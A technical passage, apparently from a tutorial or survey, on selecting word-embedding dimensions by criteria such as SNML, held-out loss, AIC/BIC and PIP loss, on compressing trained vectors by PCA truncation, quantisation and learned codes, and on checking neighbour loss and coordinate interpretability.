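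L(D) = −log P(D; θ̂(D)) + log Σ P(D′; θ̂(D′)), summed over all possible data sets D′

Here θ̂(D) denotes the parameters that best fit the data D. The sum covers every possible data set of the same size, each with its own best parameters. If the parameters are fixed in advance, the sum is 1 and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows with the range of data sets the model can fit well.

In the toy corpus, "car" appeared 16 times with "passenger" and 8 times with "cargo", and "truck" did the reverse. One could describe these 48 observations with a single probability of "passenger" for both words, or with a separate probability for each:

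| Model | Bits for the data | Bits for flexibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared probability | 48.0 | 3.2 | 51.2 |
| Two separate probabilities | 44.1 | 5.5 | 49.6 |

The code with separate probabilities is 1.6 bits shorter, so the difference between the words is worth recording. If the counts had been 14 and 10 instead of 16 and 8, the separate model would need 52.6 bits and the shared one would need fewer. Choosing between these models is the same kind of decision as choosing whether to keep the fourth pattern in the toy table.

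### Encoding one word pair at a time

Hung and Yamanishi (2021) applied the principle to skip-gram in *Word2vec Skip-Gram Dimensionality Selection via Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, which first circulated in 2020. They used both the version with negative sampling and the original version, which calculates a probability for every context word in the vocabulary.

The exact NML code is impossible to compute for skip-gram, because the sum would require training a model on every possible corpus. Hung and Yamanishi replaced it with sequential normalised maximum likelihood (SNML), which encodes the word-context pairs one after another. For each pair, the program tries every context word in the vocabulary as the next observation, retrains the model with it, and notes the probability that the retrained model gives it. The cost of the actual context word c is then

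−log P(c | w; trained with c) + log Σ P(c′ | w; trained with c′), summed over all context words c′

Suppose "car" has so far appeared three times with "passenger" and once with "cargo". The best-fitting probability of the next word becomes 4/5 if that word is "passenger" and 2/5 if it is "cargo". These add up to 1.2, and dividing by this total gives 0.67 for "passenger" and 0.33 for "cargo". "Passenger" then takes 0.58 bits to encode, compared with 0.32 bits at a probability of 4/5. A model with more dimensions can adapt more closely to each candidate, which increases the total and lengthens the code for every pair.

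With 30,000 context words, each pair would still require 30,000 rounds of retraining. Hung and Yamanishi used two shortcuts:

- **Encoding only part of the corpus.** Only the difference in code length between dimensions matters, and the last few thousand pairs are usually enough to show it. In their tests, 6,000 pairs could separate 30 dimensions from 65, or 130 from 200. Even a million pairs could not separate 60, 65 and 70.
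- **Sampling the vocabulary.** They estimated the sum from a random tenth of the context words. With 3,000 words, the average error was 0.0045 per pair, compared with 0.042 for a sample of 300.

They also replaced full retraining with a small adjustment of the existing vectors for each added pair.

### Why AIC and BIC lack their usual justification

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) charge for flexibility by counting parameters:

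AIC = 2K − 2 ln P

BIC = K ln n − 2 ln P

K is the number of parameters, n the number of observations, and P the probability that the trained model gives to the data. The best model is the one with the lowest value. With 30,000 words and 30,000 context words, each extra dimension adds 60,000 parameters. Under AIC, the extra dimension is worthwhile if it raises ln P by more than 60,000. Under BIC, with 100 million word-context pairs, the increase must be more than 550,000. *Multi-Scale Node Embeddings for Graph Modeling and Generation* (2024) notes that the choice of criterion is debated and uses BIC for embeddings of networks.

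The theory behind both criteria assumes that the estimated parameters approach their true values as the data grow. Hung and Yamanishi point out that skip-gram has no single set of true values, because different vectors can fit the same corpus equally well. For example, rotating all the vectors the same way doesn't change the fit.

The theory also requires plenty of data for each parameter. Hung and Yamanishi kept words that occurred at least 73 times and used a window of five words, so the rarest words had at most 730 neighbours from which to estimate all their coordinates. AIC and BIC may still choose a good dimension, but only experiments can show whether they do.

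### Results on Text8 and Wikipedia

Hung and Yamanishi first used artificial data, for which they knew the true probability of every context word. For the original skip-gram, the model with 16 dimensions came closest to those probabilities. SNML selected 17 dimensions, while AIC selected 10. With negative sampling, 20 dimensions were best, and SNML selected 15, BIC 10 and AIC 30.

They then compared the criteria on Text8 and on the first 20,000 articles of English Wikipedia. Held-out loss, the simplest criterion, is the average prediction error on pairs set aside before training. The last four columns give the sizes that scored best on the human-made tests:

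| Model and corpus | SNML | Held-out loss | AIC | PIP loss | WordSim353 | MTurk771 | MEN | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original skip-gram, Text8 | 65 | 65 | no minimum found | 120 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Negative sampling, Text8 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 105 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Original skip-gram, Wikipedia | 130 | 130 | 200 | too large to run | 130 | 110 | 100 | 180 |

SNML's choice was within or close to the range of the test results in all three cases. BIC reached no minimum over the sizes Hung and Yamanishi tried. They conclude that SNML beat the PIP loss on all four tests with negative sampling, but their table contradicts this for analogies, where the best size was 95, closer to the PIP loss's 105 than to SNML's 70.

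Being closer to the best size also didn't always mean a better score. Their appendix lists the scores for negative sampling on Text8:

| Dimensions | WordSim353 | MTurk771 | MEN | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (SNML) | 69.2 | 54.0 | 71.1 | 31% |
| 105 (PIP loss) | 66.5 | 56.2 | 70.4 | 32% |

Each choice won two tests. The scores also fluctuated between neighbouring sizes. For example, the MTurk771 score rose from 52.1 at 160 dimensions to 55.2 at 170, although nothing suggests that ten more dimensions improved the vectors.

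The best dimensions are hard to reproduce. On the same corpus, Yin and Shen found that skip-gram did best with 220 dimensions on analogies and 102 on MTurk771, while Hung and Yamanishi found 95 and 60. Hung and Yamanishi didn't test negative sampling above 200 dimensions, but its accuracy on analogies had already fallen from 33% at 90 dimensions to 30% at 200. The two teams prepared the text and trained their models differently, which can change the best dimension by more than the difference between the dimensions that two selection methods choose.

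### Held-out loss is nearly as good

Held-out loss gave the same dimension as SNML in two of the three cases and a dimension only 10 lower in the third. This agreement makes sense because held-out loss is closely related to code length. Grünwald and Roos describe a code that predicts each observation using only the earlier ones. After three "passengers" and one "cargo", a standard version of this code gives "passenger" a probability of 0.7, close to SNML's 0.67. Encoding only the last few thousand pairs of a corpus this way gives a code length that is practically the held-out loss on those pairs.

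Hung and Yamanishi prefer SNML partly because it doesn't require setting data aside. In a large corpus, though, a small held-out sample is enough, and one can train the final model on the whole text after choosing the dimension. Held-out loss also avoids SNML's repeated retraining. Both methods require training a model at every candidate dimension, which is the main computation in a sweep.

With negative sampling, every dimension should be tested on the same held-out pairs and the same random pairs, because the differences in loss are tiny. On Text8, the loss was 3.2093 at 60 dimensions and 3.2106 at 70. Setting aside whole documents is safer than setting aside scattered pairs, as it is when splitting the corpus for the PIP loss. Training length also matters. Hung and Yamanishi trained the original skip-gram on Text8 for 200 passes, which is long enough for large models to fit chance patterns.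 Stopping each model when its held-out loss stops falling could favour a larger dimension.

Using either criterion means assuming that the model that best predicts neighbouring words also has the most useful vectors. Frequent words account for most of the pairs, so poor vectors for rare words hardly affect either score.

### More data can justify more dimensions

With the original skip-gram, SNML gave twice as many dimensions for the Wikipedia articles as for Text8. Lizotte, Young and Allard (2026), in *How many dimensions do networks need?*, used networks with a known dimension to study the effect of data size. They placed each node of a network in hyperbolic space and linked nearby nodes more often than distant ones. Their code describes the links and the rounded coordinates of every node, so an extra dimension shortens it only if it saves more bits on the links than its coordinates add.

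For a network of 1,000 nodes generated in four dimensions, the fit kept improving beyond four dimensions, but the code length was shortest at four. With fewer nodes, the method often chose too small a dimension, because a few points can lie almost within a lower-dimensional part of the space. It failed for networks generated in two dimensions, where the chosen dimension kept rising with the number of nodes. Lizotte and colleagues attribute this to difficulty finding the best positions for the nodes.

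So the dimension with the shortest code is the one the available data can support, and a larger sample from the same source may support a higher one. Lizotte and colleagues found that, on real networks, the dimensions from their method had no significant correlation with those from three other methods. They question whether it makes sense to look for a single definition of the optimal dimension.

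### Correcting the PIP loss for word frequency

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency-aware Dimension Selection for Static Word Embedding by Mixed Product Distance*, argue that very frequent words distort the choice of dimension. (Lingfeng Shen, the first author, is not the Shen of Yin and Shen.) To test this, they took a large news corpus and added copies of one of its sentences until the copies equalled 10% of the original number of sentences. The best score on WordSim353 stayed at 69.1, but the score at the dimension chosen by the PIP loss fell from 65.5 to 63.5, and the score at the one chosen by Wang's PCA shortcut fell from 64.4 to 63.2. Removing duplicate sentences would prevent this extreme case, but ordinary text also has very frequent words.

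Their method splits the corpus into two halves and applies SVD to each, which gives two sets of vectors, X and X̂. It compares them by a rescaled PIP loss:

d_r = ‖XXᵀ − X̂X̂ᵀ‖² / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖X̂X̂ᵀ‖ )

The program then removes or weakens the strongest principal components, which tend to reflect word frequency more than meaning, and calculates a second distance, d_p, from the processed vectors. The mixed product distance is √(d_r · d_p), and the method chooses the dimension that minimizes this distance. Shen and colleagues keep d_r because the strongest components also contain some useful information. In their tests, the combination worked better than either distance alone.

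They trained GloVe and CBOW vectors at the chosen dimensions. For comparison, they trained a model at every second size from 50 to 1,000 and took the best score on each test:

| Vectors and test | PIP loss | PCA shortcut | Mixed product distance | Best of all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim353 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| GloVe, rare words | 31.5 | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| CBOW, sentiment of film reviews | 63.6 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
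| CBOW, following a dialogue | 72.5 | 72.7 | 83.4 | 85.6 |

Raters also judged the nearest neighbours of English names and terms in GloVe vectors on a scale from 0 to 2, giving an average of 1.29 to the vectors chosen by the mixed product distance and 1.12 to those chosen by the PIP loss. The calculation took 6.3 minutes on one graphics card, with the vocabulary limited to 25,000 words. A sweep in steps of 10 took 14 times as long and had almost the same average score (59.0 against 59.1).

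These results are promising but hard to interpret, because Shen and colleagues don't report which dimensions the methods chose. A seven-point gap on film reviews is surprisingly large for a change of dimension alone. Chance also raises the results in the "best of all sizes" column, which takes the highest of 476 scores.

A more basic problem with the definition is that d_r measures how much the two halves disagree but does not penalize patterns missing from both, since both sets of vectors have the same dimension k. In the earlier example with patterns of strength 10, 5, 2 and 1, the noise per pattern was 0.02 for k = 1 and 0.20 for k = 3. Minimizing noise alone would therefore give k = 1, which is nearly useless. Anyone using the method needs a sensible lower limit on k, and that limit may largely determine the dimension chosen.

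### A rule based on vocabulary size

Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2020), in *The Principle of Minimum Entropy (Part 6)*, wanted only a rough figure and derived one a day after coming across Hung and Yamanishi's paper:

n > 8.33 ln N

Here n is the dimension and N the number of words. The derivation starts from a model that gives each pair of word and context word a probability proportional to e^(u·v), where u and v are their vectors. Su assumes the coordinates are typically of size 1, so each vector has length √n, and that the vectors point in random directions. The inner product of two vectors at angle θ is then n cos θ.

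The entropy of the model measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the N² pairs. If all pairs were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 ln N. In a space with many dimensions, most of the probability goes to pairs with a cosine near 0.618, and this lowers the entropy by about 0.24n. The result is

H ≈ 2 ln N − 0.24n

Setting H below zero gives the rule. The actual entropy of a finite set of pairs can't be negative, but Su interprets the negative value as a sign that N words are too few to fill the space, so n dimensions are more than enough.

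The rule gives 77 dimensions for 10,000 words and 107 for 400,000. The logarithm must be natural, since base 10 would give only 33 and 47. In *Analysis of the Usability of the Dimension Formula "n > 8.33 log N"* (2021), Su argues that these figures match the dimensions of around 100 that people used when training their own vectors. This evidence is indirect, and Su offers no experiment that tests the coefficient.

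The coefficient depends heavily on the assumed length of the vectors. If the typical coordinate were 0.71 instead of 1, the same derivation would give 21.3 ln N, or 274 dimensions for 400,000 words. The rule also doesn't account for the amount of text, the noise in the counts, the training method or the intended use. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words it gives 86 dimensions, which fits Hung and Yamanishi's skip-gram results on Text8. But it would give the same figure for GloVe, whose best dimensions on that corpus were between 220 and 860 in Yin and Shen's tests. For the toy corpus of eight words it gives 17, although eight words never need more than eight dimensions.

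### Comparing the selection methods

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Main assumption | Answer for skip-gram on Text8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Corpus and test set | One or more training runs per size | The test resembles the intended use | 56–220 |
| PCA shortcut | Corpus and test set | Two training runs | Shortened vectors level off at the same size as trained ones | 1–65 dimensions from the sweep's answer |
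| Held-out loss | Corpus | One training run per size | Better prediction means better vectors | 60–65 |
| SNML | Corpus | One training run per size, plus repeated small updates | As for held-out loss; the shortcuts are accurate enough | 65–70 |
| AIC | Corpus | One training run per size | The parameters approach true values | 70, or no minimum |
| BIC | Corpus | One training run per size | As for AIC | No minimum |
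| PIP loss | Corpus | Matrix decompositions; 42 minutes on Text8 | Errors are independent and equally large | 105–129 |
| Mixed product distance | Corpus | Matrix decompositions; 6 minutes for 25,000 words | Agreement between halves indicates quality | Not reported |
| Equal distances | Corpus | A search for words with equal similarities | Exact ties in similarity matter | Not reported; 19 for the Brown corpus |
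| 8.33 ln N | Vocabulary size | None | Vectors have random directions and length √n | 86 for 30,000 words |

Criteria that use only the corpus select dimensions from 60 to 129, but the choice within this range may matter little. In Hung and Yamanishi's tests with negative sampling, increasing the dimension from 60 to 130 changed the scores on WordSim353 and MEN by less than one point and raised analogy accuracy from 31% to 32%. The MTurk771 score fell by 2.6 points, although it was almost as high at 105 dimensions as at 60. When results are this flat, held-out loss is a reasonable criterion for someone who has no test set but can train embeddings of several sizes, and the smaller dimension saves memory.

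A program that uses the vectors may still need a much larger dimension, as Melamud and colleagues' sentiment program did. A criterion calculated from the corpus alone does not measure how well the vectors work for that program's task.

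## Shrinking trained vectors and checking what is lost

Someone who needs long vectors but lacks the memory for them can train them at full size and compress them afterwards. A table takes up

number of words × numbers per word × bits per number

so one can either store fewer numbers per word or store each number more coarsely. For the 400,000 words in one of the 2014 GloVe tables, the options compare as follows:

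| Stored for each word | Bits per word | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| 300 numbers of 32 bits | 9,600 | 480 MB |
| 150 numbers of 32 bits | 4,800 | 240 MB |
| 50 numbers of 32 bits | 1,600 | 80 MB |
| 300 numbers of 4 bits | 1,200 | 60 MB |
| 300 numbers of 1 bit | 300 | 15 MB |

Cutting the vectors from 300 numbers to 50 removes the same 250 directions from every word's vector, while rounding keeps all 300 directions but adds an error to every number.

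### Removing the strongest components

The usual way to shorten trained vectors is PCA truncation, which keeps only each word's coordinates along the k strongest principal components. This can sharply lower scores on word-similarity benchmarks. In *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings*, Raunak (2017) cut GloVe vectors from 300 dimensions to 150 this way, and their WordSim353 score (correlation multiplied by 100) fell from 60.5 to 46.5.

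The cause seems to be the strongest components, which PCA keeps. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined six sets of word vectors and found that each set has a large average vector, between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. After they subtracted this average, around ten of the 300 directions still had far more variance than the rest, and the first two largely reflected word frequency.

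A strong component that reflects word frequency can hide similarity in meaning. For example, suppose the first coordinate reflects frequency and the other two reflect meaning. The common word "cat" has the vector (−3, 1, 0), and the rarer words "kitten" and "cargo" have (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). "Kitten" then has a cosine of 0.9 with "cargo" and −0.8 with "cat". Without the first coordinate, these cosines are 0 and 1, respectively. PCA truncation makes the problem worse because dropping weak components gives the strong ones a larger share of every cosine.

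Mu and Viswanath's remedy is to subtract the average vector μ from every word vector v and then remove the strongest D components, whose directions are uᵢ:

v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ, summed over the D strongest components

As a rule of thumb, they set D to about a hundredth of the dimension, or 3 for 300-dimensional vectors. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives the reasoning behind this: frequency arguably has nothing to do with a word's meaning, so removing it should improve similarity scores. It did on most tests, especially for GloVe:

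| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| Rare words | 53.7 | 54.3 | 46.4 | 52.0 |
| SimLex999 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Google analogies | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Similarity of sentences | 60.9 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 56.8 |

Analogy scores barely changed. Mu and Viswanath suggest that subtracting one word vector from another already cancels much of what all words share.

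### Halving the dimension

Removing three components out of 300 saves almost no memory, so Raunak combined the removal with PCA truncation:

1. Subtract the average vector and remove the seven strongest components.
2. Use PCA to cut the vectors from 300 dimensions to 150.
3. Subtract the average and remove the seven strongest components again.

Raunak added the third step because a few components still dominated after the second. Those components are the next strongest in the original list. Removing components 1 to 7 leaves the others in the same order, so an exact PCA keeps components 8 to 157, and the third step removes 8 to 14. The whole procedure is equivalent to keeping components 15 to 157. Seven of the 150 stored coordinates are then zero for every word, so 143 would be enough.

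Raunak also tested versions with only some of the steps. Listed by the components they keep, the results for GloVe show how much damage the first seven do:

| Components kept | WordSim353 | MEN | Rare words | SimLex999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 60.5 | 73.8 | 41.2 | 37.1 |
| 1–150 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| 8–150 | 66.9 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 33.8 |
| 8–157 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 43.2 | 36.7 |
| 15–157 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 42.2 | 35.6 |

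Across 12 similarity tests, the full procedure beat the original GloVe vectors on seven and raised the average score by 2.7 points. Three of those seven tests are WordSim353 and two of its subsets, so the seven wins are not independent. With fastText vectors, the procedure beat the originals on four tests and lowered the average score by half a point.

The comparison also mixes the effect of shortening the vectors with the effect of removing their dominant components, because those components were removed from the short vectors but not from the original 300-dimensional ones. A fairer test would remove them from both. The results usefully show that, on similarity tests, half-size vectors without those components can match full-size vectors with them, but they don't show that halving the dimension loses nothing.

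Other tasks were less forgiving. Raunak, Gupta and Metze (2019), in *Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings*, represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and trained a simple linear classifier on these averages. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task and vectors | 300 (original) | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GloVe | 75.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
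| Film reviews, word2vec | 77.7 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Types of question, GloVe | 68.0 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Types of question, word2vec | 83.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 64.6 |

At 200 dimensions, the reduced vectors lost no more than about one point on film reviews, but the classifier for question types lost 2.6 points with GloVe, 5.6 with word2vec and 8.4 with fastText. The paper's conclusion that reduced vectors lose no more than about one point therefore doesn't hold for question types.

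### What the components contain

In a follow-up study, *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason. They divided the 300 principal components into the strongest 100, the middle 100 and the weakest 100, and trained classifiers on each group separately. In GloVe, the three groups hold 53%, 37% and 10% of the variance. On film reviews, their classifiers scored 70.7, 73.0 and 67.6, compared with 75.7 for all 300 components. The weakest group did almost as well as the strongest with less than a fifth of its variance.

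The order of components by variance carries information about their usefulness, but the size of the variance is misleading. Over nine tasks and three sets of vectors, Raunak and colleagues found that the group of components with the most variance beat the group with the least in 25 of 27 comparisons. They call variance a weak guide to usefulness, which is a stronger conclusion than these results support. Some of the tasks are also poor tests of what vectors contain. In classifying questions by type, random vectors scored 70.0, more than GloVe's 68.0, probably because a classifier only has to recognise words such as "who" and "where".

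To look for grammar, they represented each word by its coordinate along one component and averaged these coordinates over a sentence. A classifier then used the average to predict either how many levels the sentence's grammatical tree has or which phrases make up its top level. Single components averaged 18.4% on the first task, where guessing gives 12.5%, and 6.7% on the second, where guessing gives 5%. Scores showed no trend from strong components to weak ones. The best component on each task was among the weakest 100, but this means little because the scores varied by less than a point and one of the 300 components had to score highest.

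Grammatical information is therefore spread over the whole list, which explains how a low-variance component can be necessary. In the toy table from the start, the contrast between "car" and "truck" makes up only a thirtieth of the total squared strength (1 out of 16 + 9 + 4 + 1), but it is the only thing that distinguishes the two words. A high-variance component, such as frequency, can be useless for comparing meanings.

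Whether the strongest components are expendable also depends on the task. Raunak and colleagues removed them from fastText vectors and used the rest to start training small translation systems. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Components removed | Azerbaijani to English | Belarusian to English | Galician to English |
|---|---|---|---|
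| None | 3.24 | 6.09 | 15.91 |
| 1 | 3.19 | 6.02 | 14.81 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 5.50 | 13.88 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 4.75 | 13.24 |

The scores fall at every step for all three languages, which is hard to attribute to chance. Removing five components had a small, mixed effect on sentence classification, lowering 14 of 27 scores, mostly by less than half a point. Mu and Viswanath had reported gains in 34 of 40 classification tests with neural networks, but they tried several values of D for each test and kept the best, which favours their method.

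A gentler option than removing the strong components is to shrink them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Post-processing of Word Representations via Variance Normalization and Dynamic Embedding*, multiply each of the first D components by σ_{D+1}/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i, so that each varies only as much as component D+1. They set D to 11. Removal lowered skip-gram's score on grammar analogies from 61.1 to 60.5, whereas shrinking raised it to 61.8. The average score on ten similarity tests was 47.8 for the original vectors, 49.8 after removal and 50.3 after shrinking.

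Normal PCA counts every word in the embedding table once, so thousands of rare words influence the result more than the few hundred that make up most of a text. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) instead applies PCA to 100,000 sentence vectors, each the average of the sentence's word vectors. This keeps the directions along which sentences vary most, and it works better than normal PCA on sentence tasks.

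### Rounding the numbers

Uniform quantisation, the simplest way to round, spaces 2^b levels evenly from a chosen lowest value to a chosen highest value and replaces every number with the nearest level, which takes b bits to store. With two bits and a range from −0.3 to 0.3, the levels are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so 0.17 becomes 0.1 and 0.85 becomes 0.3. With one bit there are two levels, so each number keeps only its sign.

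Rounding each coordinate to its sign preserves large differences in cosine but can lose small ones. If the coordinate axes point in random directions, two vectors at an angle θ differ in sign on about a fraction θ/π of their coordinates, so the cosine between the rounded vectors is about 1 − 2θ/π. In Google's table, "france" and "spain" have a cosine of 0.68, which is an angle of 47 degrees. After rounding, the expected cosine is 0.48, with a typical random error of 0.05 at 300 dimensions. For two words at right angles, the expected cosine is 0, with a similar error, so "spain" remains clearly closer to "france" than an unrelated word would be. But the expected cosine for "belgium", which was 0.67 before rounding, is 0.47, so the error could easily change which of the two countries is closer to "france".

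In May and colleagues' question-answering test, rounded GloVe vectors beat 50-dimensional ones that took up over five times as much memory. The rounded vectors used a 32nd of the original memory and scored only 0.47 points out of 100 lower than the original vectors. For this program, keeping all the dimensions mattered more than storing each number precisely. Placing the rounding levels where the numbers cluster, using k-means, did no better than spacing them evenly.

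The eigenspace overlap score, which predicted the performance of compressed vectors better than the PIP loss did, helps to explain this. The score can't exceed k/d when k is smaller than d, so 50 dimensions out of 300 can score at most 0.17 however well one chooses them. Rounded vectors have no such ceiling. May and colleagues also proved what the score means for linear regression. Relative to the variance of the true values, the average extra error from compression is

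(1 − overlap) − c²(d − k)/n

where n is the number of labelled examples and c² is the variance of the noise in the labels relative to the true values. The second term is an advantage of short vectors: a model with fewer weights fits less noise. With 10,000 examples and c = 1, PCA truncation from 300 to 50 dimensions gives 0.83 − 0.025, a loss of about 81% of the variance. Real programs lose far less. The proof assumes that the answers depend equally on all 300 directions, whereas real answers often depend more on the strong ones.

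For rounding to b bits, they proved that 1 − overlap is on average at most

20 / ((2^b − 1)² a⁴)

where a is 1 if all directions are equally strong and smaller otherwise. In the best case, four bits lose at most 0.09. With one bit the bound is 20, which says nothing, because the loss can't exceed 1. The proof therefore supports moderate rounding but doesn't explain the success of the most extreme kind.

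The same vector can be both shortened and rounded. At 1,200 bits per word, one could store 300 four-bit numbers or 150 eight-bit numbers. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) notes that earlier research on text embeddings varied either the dimension at full precision or the precision at full dimension, which left the best combination for a given budget unknown.

### Learned codes

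Rounding treats each number separately and ignores the fact that many words are alike. Shu and Nakayama (2017), in *Compressing Word Embeddings via Deep Compositional Code Learning*, build every word vector from a small stock of shared vectors. There are M lists (codebooks) of K vectors each. A word's code names one vector from each list, and the word's vector is their sum:

E(w) = E₁(c₁) + E₂(c₂) + … + E_M(c_M)

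With M lists of K vectors each, a word's code takes M · log₂ K bits, so 16 lists of 32 vectors give 80 bits per word. For 400,000 words, the codes would need 4 MB and the shared vectors about 0.6 MB. Together, that is less than a third of the space needed to store 300 signs per word.

A neural network learns the codes and the shared vectors together. It takes an original word vector, scores each entry in each list, adds random noise to the scores, and mixes the entries in each list in proportion to their noisy scores. Training adjusts the network and the shared vectors to reduce the squared difference between the sum of the mixtures and the original vector, and each mixture gradually settles on a single entry. At the end, each word gets the highest-scoring entry from every list. Training took about 15 minutes on four graphics cards.

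Shu and Nakayama tested the codes on film reviews, with a vocabulary of 75,000 words:

| Storage | Bits per word | Size | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 9,600 | 78 MB | 87.2% |
| Smallest 90% of numbers set to zero | varies | 11 MB | 85.0% |
| 8 lists of 64 | 48 | 0.94 MB | 86.7% |
| 16 lists of 32 | 80 | 1.23 MB | 87.4% |
| 64 lists of 8 | 192 | 2.23 MB | 88.2% |

They suggest compression may even have helped by preventing overfitting. In May and colleagues' question-answering test, learned codes lost 0.43 points at 1/32 of the original memory, practically the same as rounding. The extra training had no real benefit at that size, so learned codes make most sense when the memory limit is below one bit per number.

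Very short codes merge words. With eight lists of eight vectors, "toronto", "oakland", "phoenix", "miami", "sacramento", "denver" and "minneapolis" all received the same code, even though almost 17 million codes (8⁸) were available. Training minimizes the average error, and giving similar words the same vector adds little to that error. Merging these words does no harm when judging film reviews, but a program that answers questions about cities could no longer distinguish Toronto from Miami.

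### Training vectors to survive compression

All these methods compress vectors that were not trained to be compressed, but Matryoshka training prepares vectors for shortening. The Sentence Transformers documentation page *Matryoshka Embeddings* explains that it applies the same loss function to the full vector and to shorter versions that keep only its first coordinates, for example the first 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 of 768, and adds up the results. This trains the first 32 coordinates to be useful on their own, and users can shorten the vectors by dropping coordinates from the end. Unlike skip-gram's objective, the summed loss depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation would mix early coordinates with late ones. Rotating coordinates 33 to 64 among themselves, however, would not change it.

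Hugging Face's *Train 400x faster Static Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2025) applied the method to static embeddings. It released two models that average static vectors, one for searching English text and one for comparing sentences in many languages. On a CPU, they run 100 to 400 times faster than common contextual models.

Training can prepare vectors for rounding too. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026), in *StaRSE*, built a Russian model that stores one sign per coordinate and one length for each token (a word or part of a word). A token with length ρ and direction u gets the vector

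ρ · sign(u) / √d

The last stage of training always computes the loss from these rounded vectors but applies the updates to a full-precision copy. Because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, the gradient is computed as if the function left its input unchanged. The copy thus learns values that work well when rounded to their signs.

The finished model takes up 11.3 MiB. It averaged 51.2 on a Russian benchmark of search, classification and similarity tasks. That is 8.0 points above the best other static model in the comparison and 2.6 below a small contextual model about five times its size. These scores reflect the whole training recipe as well as the sign coding. Much like Raunak's procedure, the recipe begins by discarding the strongest principal components of an existing table and keeping the next d.

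### Comparing the vectors before and after

An average score can hide large losses for particular words. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, cut 200-dimensional static vectors by PCA and counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours remained among its ten nearest:

| Vectors | Cut to 100 | Cut to 50 | Cut to 32 |
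|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 59% | 40% | 28% |
| CBOW | 62% | 38% | 26% |
| Random indexing | 82% | 62% | 48% |

At 32 dimensions, the share of neighbours kept typically varied by about 20 percentage points from word to word. Two properties of the full vectors helped predict which words would lose more neighbours. One was how much of a word's squared length (after subtracting the average vector) lies in the directions that PCA keeps. The other was contrast, meaning how much more similar a word is to its ten nearest neighbours than to the next twenty. When contrast is low, a small change is enough to reorder the neighbours.

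Some of the lost neighbours were probably never reliable, because the skip-gram and CBOW vectors came from a small corpus of fairy tales. Training a second full-size model with a different random seed would show how much the neighbours vary without compression. If the two full-size models share only 65% of their neighbours, a compressed version that keeps 60% has lost little.

A thorough check before replacing the original table has five parts:

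1. Compare the ten nearest neighbours of every word before and after, and read through the words that lost the most. With learned codes, also list all groups of words that now have identical vectors.
2. Score each family of analogies separately. A loss on verb forms can disappear in the total.
3. Run a similarity test for rare words and compare neighbours by frequency band, since a test of mostly frequent words can miss the damage, as it did for Xue and colleagues.
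4. If several compressed versions are available, use the eigenspace overlap score to decide which to test first. It needs no labelled data, but it sometimes picks the worse of two versions.
5. Retrain the program that will use the vectors on each remaining version, with several random seeds. Weights learned for the original vectors may not suit the compressed ones.

In the last step, it helps to compare individual answers as well as accuracy, since a program can get the same number right even when many of its answers have changed.

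## Finding coordinates that people can name

In most word embeddings, the individual coordinates have no particular meaning because of rotation invariance. A rotated copy of the embedding table works just as well but has different numbers in its columns.

Suppose an embedding with two coordinates contains "horse" and "tiger". Turning the space by 45 degrees gives both words new numbers:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 1 after rotation | Coordinate 2 after rotation |
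|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2 | −1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| tiger | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

Before the rotation, a reader might call the first coordinate "size", since both animals are large, and the second "danger". After the rotation, "horse" is high on the first coordinate and "tiger" on the second, so "tame" and "wild" would fit better. Both sets of labels sound sensible, and no similarity or analogy test can show which is right.

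The random starting values help determine which version training produces. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compares two fastText models trained with the same settings on the same text, the Russian Wikipedia. For each coordinate, the study collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. These sets overlapped far more between the two models' leading coordinates after an SVD rotation than between their raw coordinates. SVD makes coordinates reproducible because the data determine which directions are strongest. But a reproducible coordinate can still blend several properties, as Raunak and colleagues found when they looked for grammar in the principal components.

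### Testing whether a coordinate makes sense

Chang and colleagues devised the word intrusion test in 2009 to judge topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied it to word vectors in 2012. It has three steps:

1. Rank the vocabulary by one coordinate and take the top four or five words.
2. Add an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking that is in the top 10% on some other coordinate.
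3. Shuffle the words and ask a person to find the intruder.

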